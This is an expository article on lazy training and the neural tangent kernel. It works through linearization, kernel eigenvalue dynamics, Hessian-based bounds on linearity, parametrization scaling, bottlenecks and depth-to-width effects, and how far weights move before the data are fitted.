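# Lazy training and the neural tangent kernel late in training: when a wide network is linear in its parameters near an interpolating solution

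## What does it mean for a neural network to be linear in its parameters?

Lazy training is a regime of neural network training in which the network stays close to a linear function of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Linear models are easy to train and analyse, so training in this regime can be solved exactly, which is not normally possible. The solution depends on the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel, and *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named the regime a few months later.

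Most of the theory concerns very wide networks and starts from their random initial parameters. Whether the linear description still holds after the network has fitted its data is a separate question, and the answer depends on the kind of linearity meant.

### Networks, residuals and solutions

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixels of an image, and θ is the vector of all trainable weights, which start at random values θ0. A toy network with a single hidden unit has just two parameters, v and w:

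f(x; v, w) = v · tanh(w x)

A real network adds up many such units and stacks them in layers. Its width m is the number of units in each hidden layer.

The training set consists of n inputs x_1, …, x_n with targets y_1, …, y_n. The residual r is the vector of the n differences f(x_i; θ) − y_i, and the squared loss is L(θ) = ½‖r‖². Some papers also divide the loss by n, which only rescales training time. An interpolating solution is a parameter setting with r = 0, where the network fits every training example exactly.

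Modern networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, so r = 0 is a system of n equations in many more unknowns, and one expects a surface of solutions. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) describe this picture in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, with a solution surface that passes close to most starting points, but they call it a hypothesis. Counterexamples are easy to construct, such as a network whose output depends on only a few of its parameters.

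Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly taking small steps against its gradient. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a smooth path that satisfies dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). It is easier to analyze, and gradient descent follows it closely when the steps are small enough.

### Linear in the weights, curved in the input

The linearization of the network at θ0 is its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters:

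f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0)

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to θ, with the input x held still. For the one-unit network the expansion reads

v0 tanh(w0 x) + (v − v0) tanh(w0 x) + (w − w0) v0 x (1 − tanh²(w0 x)).

When v0 = w0 = 1 and x = 1, moving both weights to 1.1 gives a true output of 0.881 and a linearized output of 0.880. Moving both weights to 0 gives a true output of 0 and a linearized output of −0.42. The linearization is accurate near the expansion point and poor far from it, as is typical of Taylor expansions.

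The expression above is linear in v and w but not in x, because tanh(w0 x) and its derivative are curved functions of x. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about wide networks in general, whose outputs are linear in the parameter updates but usually not in the inputs. A linearized network is therefore a linear regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features. The features of an input x are the entries of ∇f(x; θ0), one for each parameter.

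One can also expand the network around another point, such as the solution θ* where training ends. The two linearizations can be very different, so it matters which one a claim is about.

### The equation that governs the residual

The empirical neural tangent kernel (empirical NTK) is the inner product of these gradients at a pair of inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)

It is large when a change of weights that raises the output at x also raises the output at x′. On the training set it becomes an n × n matrix. If J is the matrix whose i-th row is ∇f(x_i; θ), then K = J Jᵀ. Three lines now connect the kernel to training:

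1. dθ/dt = −Jᵀ r, because Jᵀ r is the gradient of ½‖r‖².
2. dr/dt = J dθ/dt, by the chain rule, since the targets do not move.
3. Hence dr/dt = −J Jᵀ r = −K r.

This derivation is exact for differentiable networks of any width, under squared loss and gradient flow. But K depends on θ, which changes during training, so in general the equation has no closed-form solution.

Suppose, though, that K stays constant. Then r(t) = exp(−K t) r(0), and the behaviour is simplest along the eigenvectors of K. The component of the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of all the others. Suppose there are two training examples, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the residual starts with a component of size 1 along each eigenvector:

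| Time t | Component with λ = 1 | Component with λ = 0.01 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 50 | about 10⁻²² | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 460 | 0 for all purposes | 0.010 | 0.00005 |

By t = 5 the fast component has nearly vanished, but the loss has only halved. After that, the loss falls only as the slow component decays. Discrete steps do not help much. Gradient descent with step size 1 removes the fast component in one step, but it multiplies the slow component by 0.99 at each step and needs 459 steps to bring it below one hundredth.

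The eigenvalues for real data are similarly spread out. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using a network of width 10,000, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. At those rates, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 100 units of time along the first direction, 4,300 along the second and 5,900 along the third, and the other directions are slower still. Progress late in training, after the loss has become small, therefore depends mostly on the small eigenvalues. To describe this phase, the linear approximation has to stay accurate for thousands of units of time, not just the first few.

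The fixed kernel also settles what the network predicts at an input x that it never trained on. There the output obeys df(x)/dt = −K(x, X) r(t), where K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs. Putting in r(t) = exp(−K t) r(0) and integrating over all time gives

f_∞(x) = f(x; θ0) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f(X; θ0)),

provided that K has an inverse. Statisticians know this formula as kernel regression. It starts from the initial function and adds a correction, spreading the initial errors on the training examples to other inputs according to how strongly the kernel ties them together. Normally a person picks the kernel by hand. Here, as Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out, the architecture dictates it. In parameter space the same endpoint has a simple description: of all the settings that solve the linearized equations, gradient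 flow reaches the one closest to θ0.

### Lazy training and feature learning

The argument so far assumed a constant kernel. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for a suitably scaled network, the empirical NTK tends to a fixed, non-random kernel as the width grows and stays there during training. This limiting kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) proper. It stays fixed during training because the network's second derivatives shrink relative to its first derivatives as the width grows.

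In lazy training, the linearization at initialization stays accurate, so the kernel hardly changes. In feature learning, also called the rich regime, the empirical NTK changes substantially. Chizat and colleagues define lazy training by comparing the true training path with the linearized path. The two are always close at the beginning, and "lazy training" is their name for the surprising case in which they remain close until training stops.

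*From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines lazy learning by a constant kernel and rich learning by one that changes. Taken literally, this would make every nonlinear network of finite width rich, so in practice the difference is a matter of degree. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, with a kernel that evolves towards the function they are learning.

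A network can fit its training data quickly while its features change completely, so fast fitting does not show that training is lazy. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a short proof that if the smallest eigenvalue of K never falls below some λ > 0 during training, the loss is at most its initial value times exp(−2λt), however much the kernel changes.

### Three claims that sound alike

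People who say that a wide network "is linear" late in training can mean three different things. These claims differ in strength and are supported by different evidence.

Claim A is that the network stays linear around its initialization for the whole run. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) defines the linear, or lazy, regime as one in which the parameters under the true gradient flow stay close, at all times, to those under the linearized flow. This is the strongest claim and the one supported by theorems. Lee and colleagues proved that, under squared loss and with a learning rate below a threshold, the training path of a sufficiently wide network stays within a distance of order 1/√m of the linearized one, where m is the width. They also found good agreement in experiments at practical widths with small learning rates. Neither result covers a network of ordinary width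 trained with the large learning rates that practitioners prefer.

Claim B is that the network is linear in a neighbourhood of the solution θ* that it actually reaches:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*) · (θ − θ*)

Any differentiable function is approximately linear close enough to a given point, so claim B is informative only if it specifies a radius within which the approximation holds. If the weights stay within that radius for the rest of training, we can solve the late phase in the same way as before, using the kernel at the end of training (the final kernel) instead of the initial one.

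A model can be nearly linear in its parameters close to a solution even when its linearization at initialization fails badly. For example, let f(θ) = e^θ, with θ0 = 0 and a target output of 20. Gradient flow moves θ to θ* = ln 20, about 3, while the kernel, which is the squared derivative e^(2θ), grows from 1 to 400. The linearization at initialization, 1 + θ, reaches 20 at θ = 19, where the true output is about 180 million. Near θ*, however, the model is close to 20 + 20(θ − θ*). At θ* + 0.1, the true output is 22.1 and this line gives 22.0. The approximation is worse farther away. At θ* + 1, the true output is 54 and the line gives 40.

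There is less evidence for B, and it comes from measuring trained networks. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the empirical NTK of a vision transformer on 10 training points over 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply in the first 50 epochs and looked virtually the same from epoch 219 to the end. This counts against A for this run and is what we would expect under B.

A tangent kernel that stops changing late in training is only weak evidence that the network is linear in its parameters near θ*, because the kernel also stops changing when the weights stop moving, however curved the network is around them. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that a model is linear in its parameters if and only if its tangent kernel is constant, but the kernel must be constant over the whole of parameter space, not just along one training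 path. Testing for linearity near θ* requires moving the weights away from θ* and measuring how far the linear approximation remains accurate.

*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) contrasts the usual NTK analysis with one that starts from the trained network. The usual analysis examines whether the kernel at initialization is well conditioned and stays stable, whereas the other examines whether the trained network's learned gradient features are compressible. The second analysis needs neither infinite width nor small movement from initialization.

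Claim C is that the training loss is roughly quadratic around the solution:

L(θ) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

H is the Hessian of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives. Under squared loss, B implies C over the same neighbourhood, because if the outputs are linear in θ and the residual is zero at θ*, half the squared residual is quadratic in θ. A implies B when A is proved in the usual way, by showing that the second derivatives of the output are small throughout a ball around θ0 that contains the whole path. Neither converse holds. For example, the training loss depends only on the outputs at the training inputs, so it can be exactly quadratic while the output at a new input is strongly nonlinear in θ. B and C need to be restated for the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, because the outputs can grow without bound and there may be no finite θ* to expand around.

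C is the weakest of the claims, and researchers often assume it. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) lists a quadratic loss at the end of training among its assumptions, but notes that the loss Hessian can still have negative eigenvalues at that stage. Under squared loss, the Hessian cannot have negative eigenvalues at an exact interpolating solution, because the loss is at its minimum there, so negative eigenvalues are a sign that the network has not quite reached one.

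Direct tests have given evidence against C away from the solution. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) paused training at chosen steps and continued on the quadratic approximation of the loss. Once the curvature had risen to about the limit that the step size tolerates, training on the approximation quickly diverged, while training on the real loss kept making progress. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports the same contrast for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a random batch of examples. These experiments expand around points along the training path and use step sizes large enough to affect stability, so the loss could still be approximately quadratic close to an interpolating solution for small steps, but the results make it unsafe to assume that.

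## Why does a wide network become more nearly linear, and which networks do not?

Liu and colleagues proved that the second derivatives of many wide networks become small relative to the first derivatives, and their proof shows why this happens and which networks it does not cover. The proof uses the model Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the output f(x; θ) with respect to θ. Unlike the loss Hessian of claim C, H does not involve the targets or the loss. Its norm ‖H‖ is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. Because H is symmetric, this equals the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

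### A small Hessian keeps the kernel still

If a network is linear in θ, its gradient is constant, and so is its tangent kernel. The converse also holds but is less obvious, because the kernel of one input with itself is only the squared length of the gradient, and a gradient could conceivably change direction while keeping its length.

Over the whole of parameter space it cannot. Suppose the gradient of f has length c everywhere, and walk uphill from θ0 along it. The path climbs at slope c, the steepest slope available anywhere, so no shorter path gains the same height. The path must therefore be a straight line. Its points p_t = θ0 + t∇f(θ0) have height f(θ0) + c²t, for positive and negative t alike. Now take any other point q at the same height as θ0. Its distance from p_t is at least c|t|, again because no slope exceeds c. Squaring this gives

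‖q − θ0‖² − 2t (q − θ0)·∇f(θ0) + c²t² ≥ c²t².

The c²t² terms cancel, and the remaining inequality can hold for arbitrarily large t of either sign only if (q − θ0)·∇f(θ0) = 0. So all points at the same height as θ0 lie in a plane perpendicular to ∇f(θ0). The same argument works at every p_t, where the gradient is still ∇f(θ0) because the path is straight. Every θ has the same height as some p_t, so its height is f(θ0) + (θ − θ0)·∇f(θ0), which is linear in θ.

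The proof lets t go to infinity, so it does not apply to a limited region. For example, f(θ) = ‖θ‖ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at the origin, but its level sets are circles, so it is not linear even in a region that excludes the origin. Training only visits a limited region, so the useful argument is that a small Hessian implies a nearly constant kernel, not the converse.

Suppose ‖H‖ ≤ ε throughout a ball of radius R around θ0. Then:

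1. The gradient at any point of the ball differs from the gradient at θ0 by at most εR, because H is the rate at which the gradient changes.
2. Each kernel entry K(x, z) is a product of two gradients, so it changes by at most εR (‖∇f(x; θ0)‖ + ‖∇f(z; θ)‖), which is of order εR.
3. By Taylor's theorem, the output differs from its linearization at θ0 by at most ½εR².

If the gradients have length about 1, ε = 0.01 and R = 2, the kernel changes by at most about 0.04 and the output differs from its linear approximation by at most 0.02. We still need to find ε for an actual network.

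### One hidden layer

The simplest case has a single number x as input and m hidden units:

f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σ v_i σ(w_i x)

The activation σ is a smooth function such as tanh. The trainable weights w_i start as standard normal draws, while each output weight v_i stays fixed at +1 or −1. A sum of m terms with random signs has a typical size of √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the initial output of order 1.

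Each w_i appears in only one term of the sum, so every mixed second derivative is zero and H is diagonal, with entries (1/√m) v_i σ″(w_i x) x². The norm of a diagonal matrix is the largest absolute value of its entries. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in absolute value, so for |x| ≤ 1 the norm of H is at most 0.77/√m, which is 0.077 at width 100 and 0.0077 at width 10,000.

The entries of the gradient, (1/√m) v_i σ′(w_i x) x, are just as small, but there are m of them. Each squared entry is of order 1/m, so the squared length of the gradient stays of order 1 as the network widens. For tanh with x = 1, it settles at about 0.46. The Hessian, in contrast, shrinks like 1/√m.

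Suppose a move of total length 1 is spread evenly over the m weights, so that each weight shifts by 1/√m. Each unit's contribution to the output carries a factor of 1/√m, so to first order each unit changes the output by about (1/√m) · (1/√m) = 1/m. If the signs of the shifts agree with the gradient, these m changes add up to something of order 1. The second-order change from each unit is about (1/√m) · (1/m), and m of those add up to only about 1/√m. Putting the whole move into a single weight also gives a second-order change of about 1/√m, because that unit still carries the factor 1/√m.

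Liu and colleagues express the same thing through the sensitivities of the output to the hidden units, a vector with m entries v_i/√m. Its largest entry is 1/√m and its Euclidean length is 1. The Hessian norm scales with the largest entry, and the gradient norm scales with the length. The conference version of their paper gives the intuition that no unit in a layer should dominate the others.

### The two-factor model

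An even smaller model allows exact numbers:

f = (1/√m) Σ u_i v_i

All 2m weights u_i and v_i are trainable and start as standard normal draws. The network has no activation function and its input is always 1, so its only nonlinearity is the product of two trainable weights. Every network with trainable weights in successive layers contains such products.

1. The gradient has entries v_i/√m and u_i/√m. Its squared length, which is also the kernel, is the average of u_i² + v_i², or about 2.
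2. The only nonzero second derivatives pair u_i with its own v_i, and each equals 1/√m. The eigenvalues of H are therefore +1/√m and −1/√m, and ‖H‖ is exactly 1/√m at every θ.
3. To change the output by 1, to first order, the parameters must move at least 1/√2, or about 0.71.
4. The second-order error over that distance is at most ½ · (1/√m) · 0.71², which is 0.25/√m.

The bound is 0.025 at m = 100 and 0.0025 at m = 10,000. It covers the whole error because H is constant, so there are no third-order or higher terms.

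Even this bound overstates the error during training. A move reaches the bound by shifting every u_i and v_i by 0.5/√m, which hardly changes the output to first order. A gradient step instead adds multiples of v_i to u_i and of u_i to v_i, and its second-order error is f(θ0)/(4m). With an initial output of 1 and m = 100, this error is 0.0025, a tenth of the bound.

The kernel's change has an exact formula too. Under gradient flow with residual r, the chain rule gives dK/dt = −4rf/m and df/dt = −Kr. Dividing one by the other and integrating,

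K² = K0² + 4(f² − f0²)/m,

where K0 and f0 are the initial kernel and output. If the output rises from 0 to 1 at m = 100, the kernel goes from 2 to 2.01. The general bound of order εR would have allowed a change of about 0.2. The kernel here moves like 1/m and not 1/√m, because training changes the gradient along H∇f, which is nearly perpendicular to ∇f itself. The gradient therefore turns much more than it lengthens, and the kernel is its squared length.

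### Deep networks and the price of distance

With several hidden layers the Hessian is no longer sparse, because a weight in the first layer interacts with every weight above it. Liu and colleagues split H into blocks, one for each pair of layers, and bound each one. Every block is a sum over the units of some layer, with the sensitivities of the output to those units as coefficients, so the largest sensitivity again determines the scale of the bound.

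At the last hidden layer the sensitivities are v_i/√m, where the v_i are normal draws. The largest of m such draws grows only like √(log m), so no unit dominates. Going back one layer multiplies the vector by a random weight matrix, which mixes the entries and again leaves no unit dominant. Moving the weights by a fixed distance R during training changes the whole sensitivity vector by a length of order 1/√m, up to logarithms, which is too little to create a dominant unit. So ‖H‖ is of order 1/√m, up to logarithms of m, throughout a ball of any fixed radius around the random starting point. This holds for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with m the smallest hidden width. The proof needs activations with two derivatives, which excludes ReLU, max(0, z), although the three researchers who proved the result expect it to hold there too.

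"Any fixed radius" hides a cost. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, read the dependence on R off the earlier proof. For L hidden layers,

‖H‖ is at most of order R^(3L)/√m, again up to logarithms.

At R = 2, the factor R^(3L) is 8 for one hidden layer, 512 for three and about a billion for ten. The bound on H falls with the square root of the width, so keeping the bound the same requires increasing the width by the square of this factor. Doubling the radius in a network with three hidden layers therefore requires 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, times the width.

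The same paper bounds the width needed to keep the kernel on n training examples well conditioned throughout the ball. To keep the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, which starts at λ0, at or above some μ < λ0, the width must be of order n R^(6L+2)/(λ0 − μ)². The extra R² appears because the kernel's change is the Hessian norm times the distance. The ball must also be large enough to contain a solution, and the radius that guarantees this grows like 1/μ. So for a network with three hidden layers, lowering μ tenfold multiplies the required width by 10²⁰. Small eigenvalues govern the late phase of training, so the bounds are weakest in the phase where they would be most useful.

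The logarithmic factors hidden in the bound also matter. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (Zhu, Liu and Belkin, 2022) gives a later version that includes them, in which the Hessian norm is of order (log m + R)^(L²)/√m and L now counts layers of weights. For L = 3 and width m = 10,000, the logarithm alone contributes 9.2⁹, about 480 million, and dividing by √m = 100 leaves 4.8 million. Ignoring constants, the expression falls below 1 only at widths around 10³⁴.

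These are upper bounds, so they do not imply that a real network of width 10,000 is strongly nonlinear. The true values can be far lower, as in the two-factor model, whose Hessian does not grow with R at all. The theorems establish the trend with width, but a particular network has to be measured. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) computed the first corrections to the infinite-width theory for the kernel's statistics over random networks. Encouragingly, they match sampled networks from a width of about 20.

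### Is small movement the cause?

A common explanation of lazy training is that the weights of a wide network hardly move. Researchers disagree about whether this explanation is right, and the disagreement starts from the criterion Chizat and colleagues proposed.

Chizat and colleagues consider one small gradient step of size η on a loss F. The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇F‖²/F. The first derivative of the model, Df, changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖ ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖, where D²f is the second derivative. Training is lazy when the loss falls a lot while the derivative hardly changes, so the first fraction should be much larger than the second. For squared loss this becomes

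κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² much less than 1,

with everything measured at θ0. The number κ has a concrete meaning. Removing the residual takes a move of about ‖f − y‖/‖Df‖, and the second-order error over that distance is at most κ/2 times the residual. So κ/2 is the largest fraction of the required change that the linearization can get wrong. In the two-factor model with a residual of 1, κ is 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 at width 100.

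The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so training can still be lazy when κ is large. The derivation also approximates the length of the loss gradient as ‖Df‖ · ‖f − y‖, which is accurate only when the residual lies along the kernel's top eigenvectors. The parameters must move farther to remove a residual along a slow direction, and κ then understates the possible error.

One way to make κ small is to multiply the output by a large constant α. If the initial output is zero or near zero, κ falls like 1/α, because the model can fit the targets by moving its weights only slightly. Chizat and colleagues concluded that lazy training comes from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, and that nearly any model can be made lazy this way.

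Liu and colleagues object that this does not explain the constant kernel that Jacot and colleagues found in wide networks. Each weight in those networks moves by only about 1/√m, but there are so many weights that the Euclidean length of the whole move is of order 1 at any width. It cannot be smaller, because the output has to change by a fixed amount and the gradient has a fixed length. The second-order term in Taylor's theorem depends on this Euclidean length, so the small individual changes do not explain why the kernel stays constant. In the two-factor model at m = 10,000, for example, a typical weight has size 1 and moves by 0.005, while the whole vector moves by 0.71.

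They also split κ into two factors, the residual ‖f − y‖ and the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖Df‖². Multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, which makes the residual small and does not change the ratio. In the usual wide networks, the initial output is not zero and the residual is of order 1, but the ratio shrinks with width.

Liu and colleagues are right on the narrow point, but their appendix shows that Euclidean distance is not the fundamental quantity either. Suppose the weights start with variance 1/m and the formula omits the factors 1/√m, as is common in practice. The network computes the same functions as before, but the parameter vector now moves by only about 1/√m, while the kernel grows like m and the Hessian like √m. The network is still exactly as linear as it was. The size of the Hessian relative to the squared gradient also stays the same, and this is the ratio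 in Chizat and colleagues' criterion. Both groups can accept that ratio, but they disagree about what makes it small, and here the choice of scale matters more than Liu and colleagues' reply suggests.

### The multiplier in front of the sum

Take the two-factor model and replace the factor 1/√m by 1/m. The architecture and the starting weights are the same as before.

| Quantity | Factor 1/√m | Factor 1/m |
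|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length (the kernel) | 2 | 2/m |
| Norm of the model Hessian | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Distance needed to change the output by 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 √m |
| Typical change of each weight | 0.5/√m | 0.5 |
| Largest possible second-order error | 0.25/√m | 0.25 |
| κ for a residual of 1 | 0.5/√m | 0.5 |
| Kernel growth as the output goes from 0 to 1 | factor 1 + 1/(2m) | factor 1.41 |

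A vanishing Hessian is not enough by itself to make training lazy. With the factor 1/m, the Hessian is smaller than before, but the model does not become linear as m grows. The gradient is smaller too, so the weights must move much farther to fit the target, and the total effect of the curvature along the way is the same at every width. The kernel grows by 41% whether m is a hundred or a billion.

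Chizat and colleagues prove a general version for networks with one hidden layer and a multiplier α(m) in front of the sum. If each unit's contribution averages to zero at the start, then κ, averaged over random starting weights, is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m α(m)). Such a network becomes lazy whenever m α(m) grows without limit, as it does for α = 1/√m. At the critical choice α = 1/m, training approaches the mean-field limit as the width grows, following a partial differential equation for the distribution of the hidden units' weights. Features still move in this limit, however wide the network is.

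The maximal-update parametrization extends the idea to deep networks. It sets the multipliers and learning rates for each layer so that the activations in every hidden layer change by an amount of order 1 during training without the outputs diverging. For one hidden layer, it agrees with the mean-field scaling. An infinitely wide network is therefore not necessarily linear in its parameters. Two networks of the same shape can approach opposite regimes as they widen, depending on a factor that many descriptions of an architecture leave out.

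If multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^q, then making the starting weights s times larger is equivalent to making the output multiplier s^q times larger. In the two-factor model q is 2, so doubling every starting weight quadruples the squared gradient and leaves the Hessian unchanged, which cuts κ to a quarter for the same residual. But the initial output also quadruples, and unless one cancels it, the larger residual undoes this reduction.

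Chizat and colleagues tested this with a two-layer ReLU network learning a function that three hidden units could produce. In two dimensions, the units turned towards the three correct directions when the starting weights were small, but when the weights were large the network fitted the training data after barely moving. In 100 dimensions, its error on new data grew with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linearized model. Their convolutional networks for image recognition also performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime.

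### Nonlinear outputs and narrow layers

Even with the factor 1/√m, some wide networks do not become linear. One example is a model φ(f) that applies a nonlinear function φ to the output of a wide network f. By the chain rule, its kernel at an input is φ′(f)² times the kernel of f. The kernel of f is nearly constant, but f has to change to fit the data, and φ′(f) changes with it. For the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and 0.09 at an output of 0.9. Moving a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore shrinks the kernel by a factor of nearly 8, at every width. The nonlinearity comes from the term φ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ in the model's Hessian, which does not shrink as the network widens because its size depends on the full length of the gradient.

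Liu and colleagues checked this on 60 points in three classes, with widths from 30 to a million. From a single set of trained weights, they computed one kernel for the outputs before a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, and another for the outputs after it. The kernel before the softmax changed less and less as the width grew, while the kernel after it changed substantially at every width. This is the clearest evidence against small movement as the explanation, since the same movement of the weights left one kernel nearly constant at large widths and the other far from constant. The result also depends on what counts as the model, because the softmax can equally be treated as part of the loss.

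Even with this kind of nonlinearity, gradient descent with small steps drives the squared loss to zero exponentially fast if the network is wide enough and the slope of φ stays above some positive number everywhere. These conditions keep the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel above a positive constant, which gives the exponential rate.

A narrow layer between wide ones can also keep a network from becoming nearly linear. Liu and colleagues analyse a network whose middle hidden layer is a single unit with value s. All m units of the next layer take s as their input, so their curvatures in s add up. With the activation ½z² that they use, the output is ½cs², where c depends only on the weights above the bottleneck and is of order 1 at any width. The output is therefore c/2 times the square of a smaller network's output, and the squaring acts like a nonlinear output function. They prove that,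 with high probability, the Hessian norm stays above a positive constant as the wide layers grow.

The effect weakens gradually as the narrow layer widens. In an experiment with the other hidden layers at width 10,000, the relative change of the kernel during training fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck width as that width increased from 3 units to 1,000. The narrowest layer therefore determines how nearly linear the network is, however wide the other layers are.

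### Networks without regular layers

Zhu and colleagues ask how much of this depends on equal-width layers. They allow any feedforward network, meaning any set of units joined by weighted connections that never form a loop. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, divides the sum by the square root of the number of inputs, and applies a smooth activation. They define the width m as the smallest number of incoming connections to any unit beyond the first layer, which is the usual width for ordinary fully connected networks.

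The earlier proofs break down here because some units may have vastly more inputs than others, and the old bounds grow with the largest number of inputs. Zhu and colleagues use a recursive argument. The Hessian of a unit is a sum of the Hessians of its inputs with random normal weights as coefficients, and such a sum is typically much smaller than its worst case. Dividing by the square root of the number of inputs then cancels the dependence on that number. If the number of layers is fixed and no unit has more inputs than some fixed power of m, the Hessian norm again falls like 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, and the distance from the linearization is of order R^(L²+2)/√m. The theorem also shows that the input to each hidden unit is a nearly linear function of the weights that feed into it.

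The class includes networks in which every layer feeds all later ones, and networks with connections deleted at random. With small changes, the proof also covers skip connections and shared weights, but attention layers need a separate argument. To test the prediction, Zhu and colleagues randomly deleted half the weights of a small densely connected network and trained it on 10 images, at widths from 2 to 4,096. The largest relative change of the kernel fell roughly as 1/√m as the width m grew.

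Their result also shows that a few units with only one input each do not spoil the linearity, as long as well-connected units greatly outnumber them. A bottleneck is harmful when everything has to pass through it.

### Depth comparable to width

All of these theorems assume that depth stays fixed as width grows, and their conclusion fails if the two grow together. A random layer of width m multiplies the squared length of its input by a factor that typically differs from 1 by order 1/√m. These factors multiply over L layers, so the logarithm of the signal's size behaves like a random walk and ends up about √(L/m) from its average. This deviation is about 0.1 at depth 10 and width 1,000. It is about 1 at depth 100 and width 100, and doubling both leaves it unchanged.

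Hanin and Nica (2019) proved in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for random ReLU networks, the variance of the kernel relative to its squared average grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. So two random draws of the same deep network can have very different kernels. The average change in the kernel from the first training step, relative to the kernel's average, also grows exponentially with this ratio. If depth and width go to infinity together, the limiting kernel is random and changes during training. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) expands around the infinite-width network and also finds that the corrections grow with depth divided by width. Judging how nearly linear a network is therefore requires knowing its depth as well as its width.

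## Does the approximation made at initialization last until the training data are fitted?

Claim A holds if training reaches an interpolating solution before the weights leave the region where the model Hessian is small. In a wide network, that region includes a ball of any fixed radius around θ0, so we need to know how far the weights move. For squared loss, we can bound this distance in terms of the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel K.

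### The length of the path

Suppose every eigenvalue of K stays at or above some μ > 0 during training.

1. The weights move at speed ‖dθ/dt‖ = ‖Jᵀr‖ = √(rᵀKr).
2. Since dr/dt = −Kr, the length of the residual falls at the rate rᵀKr/‖r‖.
3. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the distance travelled per unit of decrease in ‖r‖, which is ‖r‖/√(rᵀKr). This is at most 1/√μ, because rᵀKr ≥ μ‖r‖².
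4. The residual can shrink by at most ‖r(0)‖ in total, so the whole path is no longer than ‖r(0)‖/√μ.

Time does not appear in the bound. The path has finite length even though gradient flow needs infinite time to fit the data exactly.

For the earlier example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and a residual component of 1 along each eigenvector, the bound is √2/0.1, or 14.1. When the kernel is constant, removing a component r_i along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_i moves the weights by exactly |r_i|/√λ_i. This is 1 for the fast component and 10 for the slow one, for a combined distance of 10.05. At t = 5, when the loss has halved, the weights are only 1.1 from initialization. They cover the other nine tenths of the distance while the loss falls slowly, so the linearization at initialization has to stay accurate over the largest distance late in training.

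### A short path and a steady kernel

The path bound assumes that K stays well conditioned, which in turn requires the path to be short. A standard argument avoids this circularity. Let λ0 be the smallest eigenvalue of K at initialization, and let ε bound the Hessian norm of each training output in a ball of radius R around θ0.

1. Inside the ball, J changes by at most √n εR. Its smallest singular value starts at √λ0, so it stays above √λ0 − √n εR.
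2. Choose R = √λ0/(2√n ε). The smallest singular value then stays above √λ0/2, and every eigenvalue of K stays above λ0/4.
3. As long as the weights are inside the ball, the path is therefore no longer than 2‖r(0)‖/√λ0.
4. If this length is less than R, the weights never reach the edge of the ball, because a path that got there would have to be at least R long. So they stay inside forever, and the loss falls exponentially to zero.

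The requirement in step 4 rearranges to

√n ε ‖r(0)‖ < λ0/4.

*Deep learning* states the same condition, but with the fastest rate at which J can change in place of √n ε. For the two-factor model with one example and a residual of 1, the condition holds for any width above 4. It is much harder to satisfy with many examples and a small eigenvalue. With 100 examples, residuals of about 1 each, ε = 1/√m and λ0 = 0.001, it requires a width above 1.6 × 10¹¹.

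### The theorem for deep networks

Lee and colleagues carried this argument through for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. They assume that:

- the hidden layers have equal widths, or widths that grow in proportion;
- the training inputs are distinct and bounded;
- the activation has a bounded derivative that itself changes at a bounded rate, which excludes ReLU;
- the limiting kernel on the training set has a smallest eigenvalue λ_min above zero;
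- the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

For a fixed data set, as the width m grows, the change in the kernel and the gap between the true and linearized outputs are both of order 1/√m, with probability as close to 1 as one likes. This holds at every time t ≥ 0 and, for the outputs, at any input of length at most 1.

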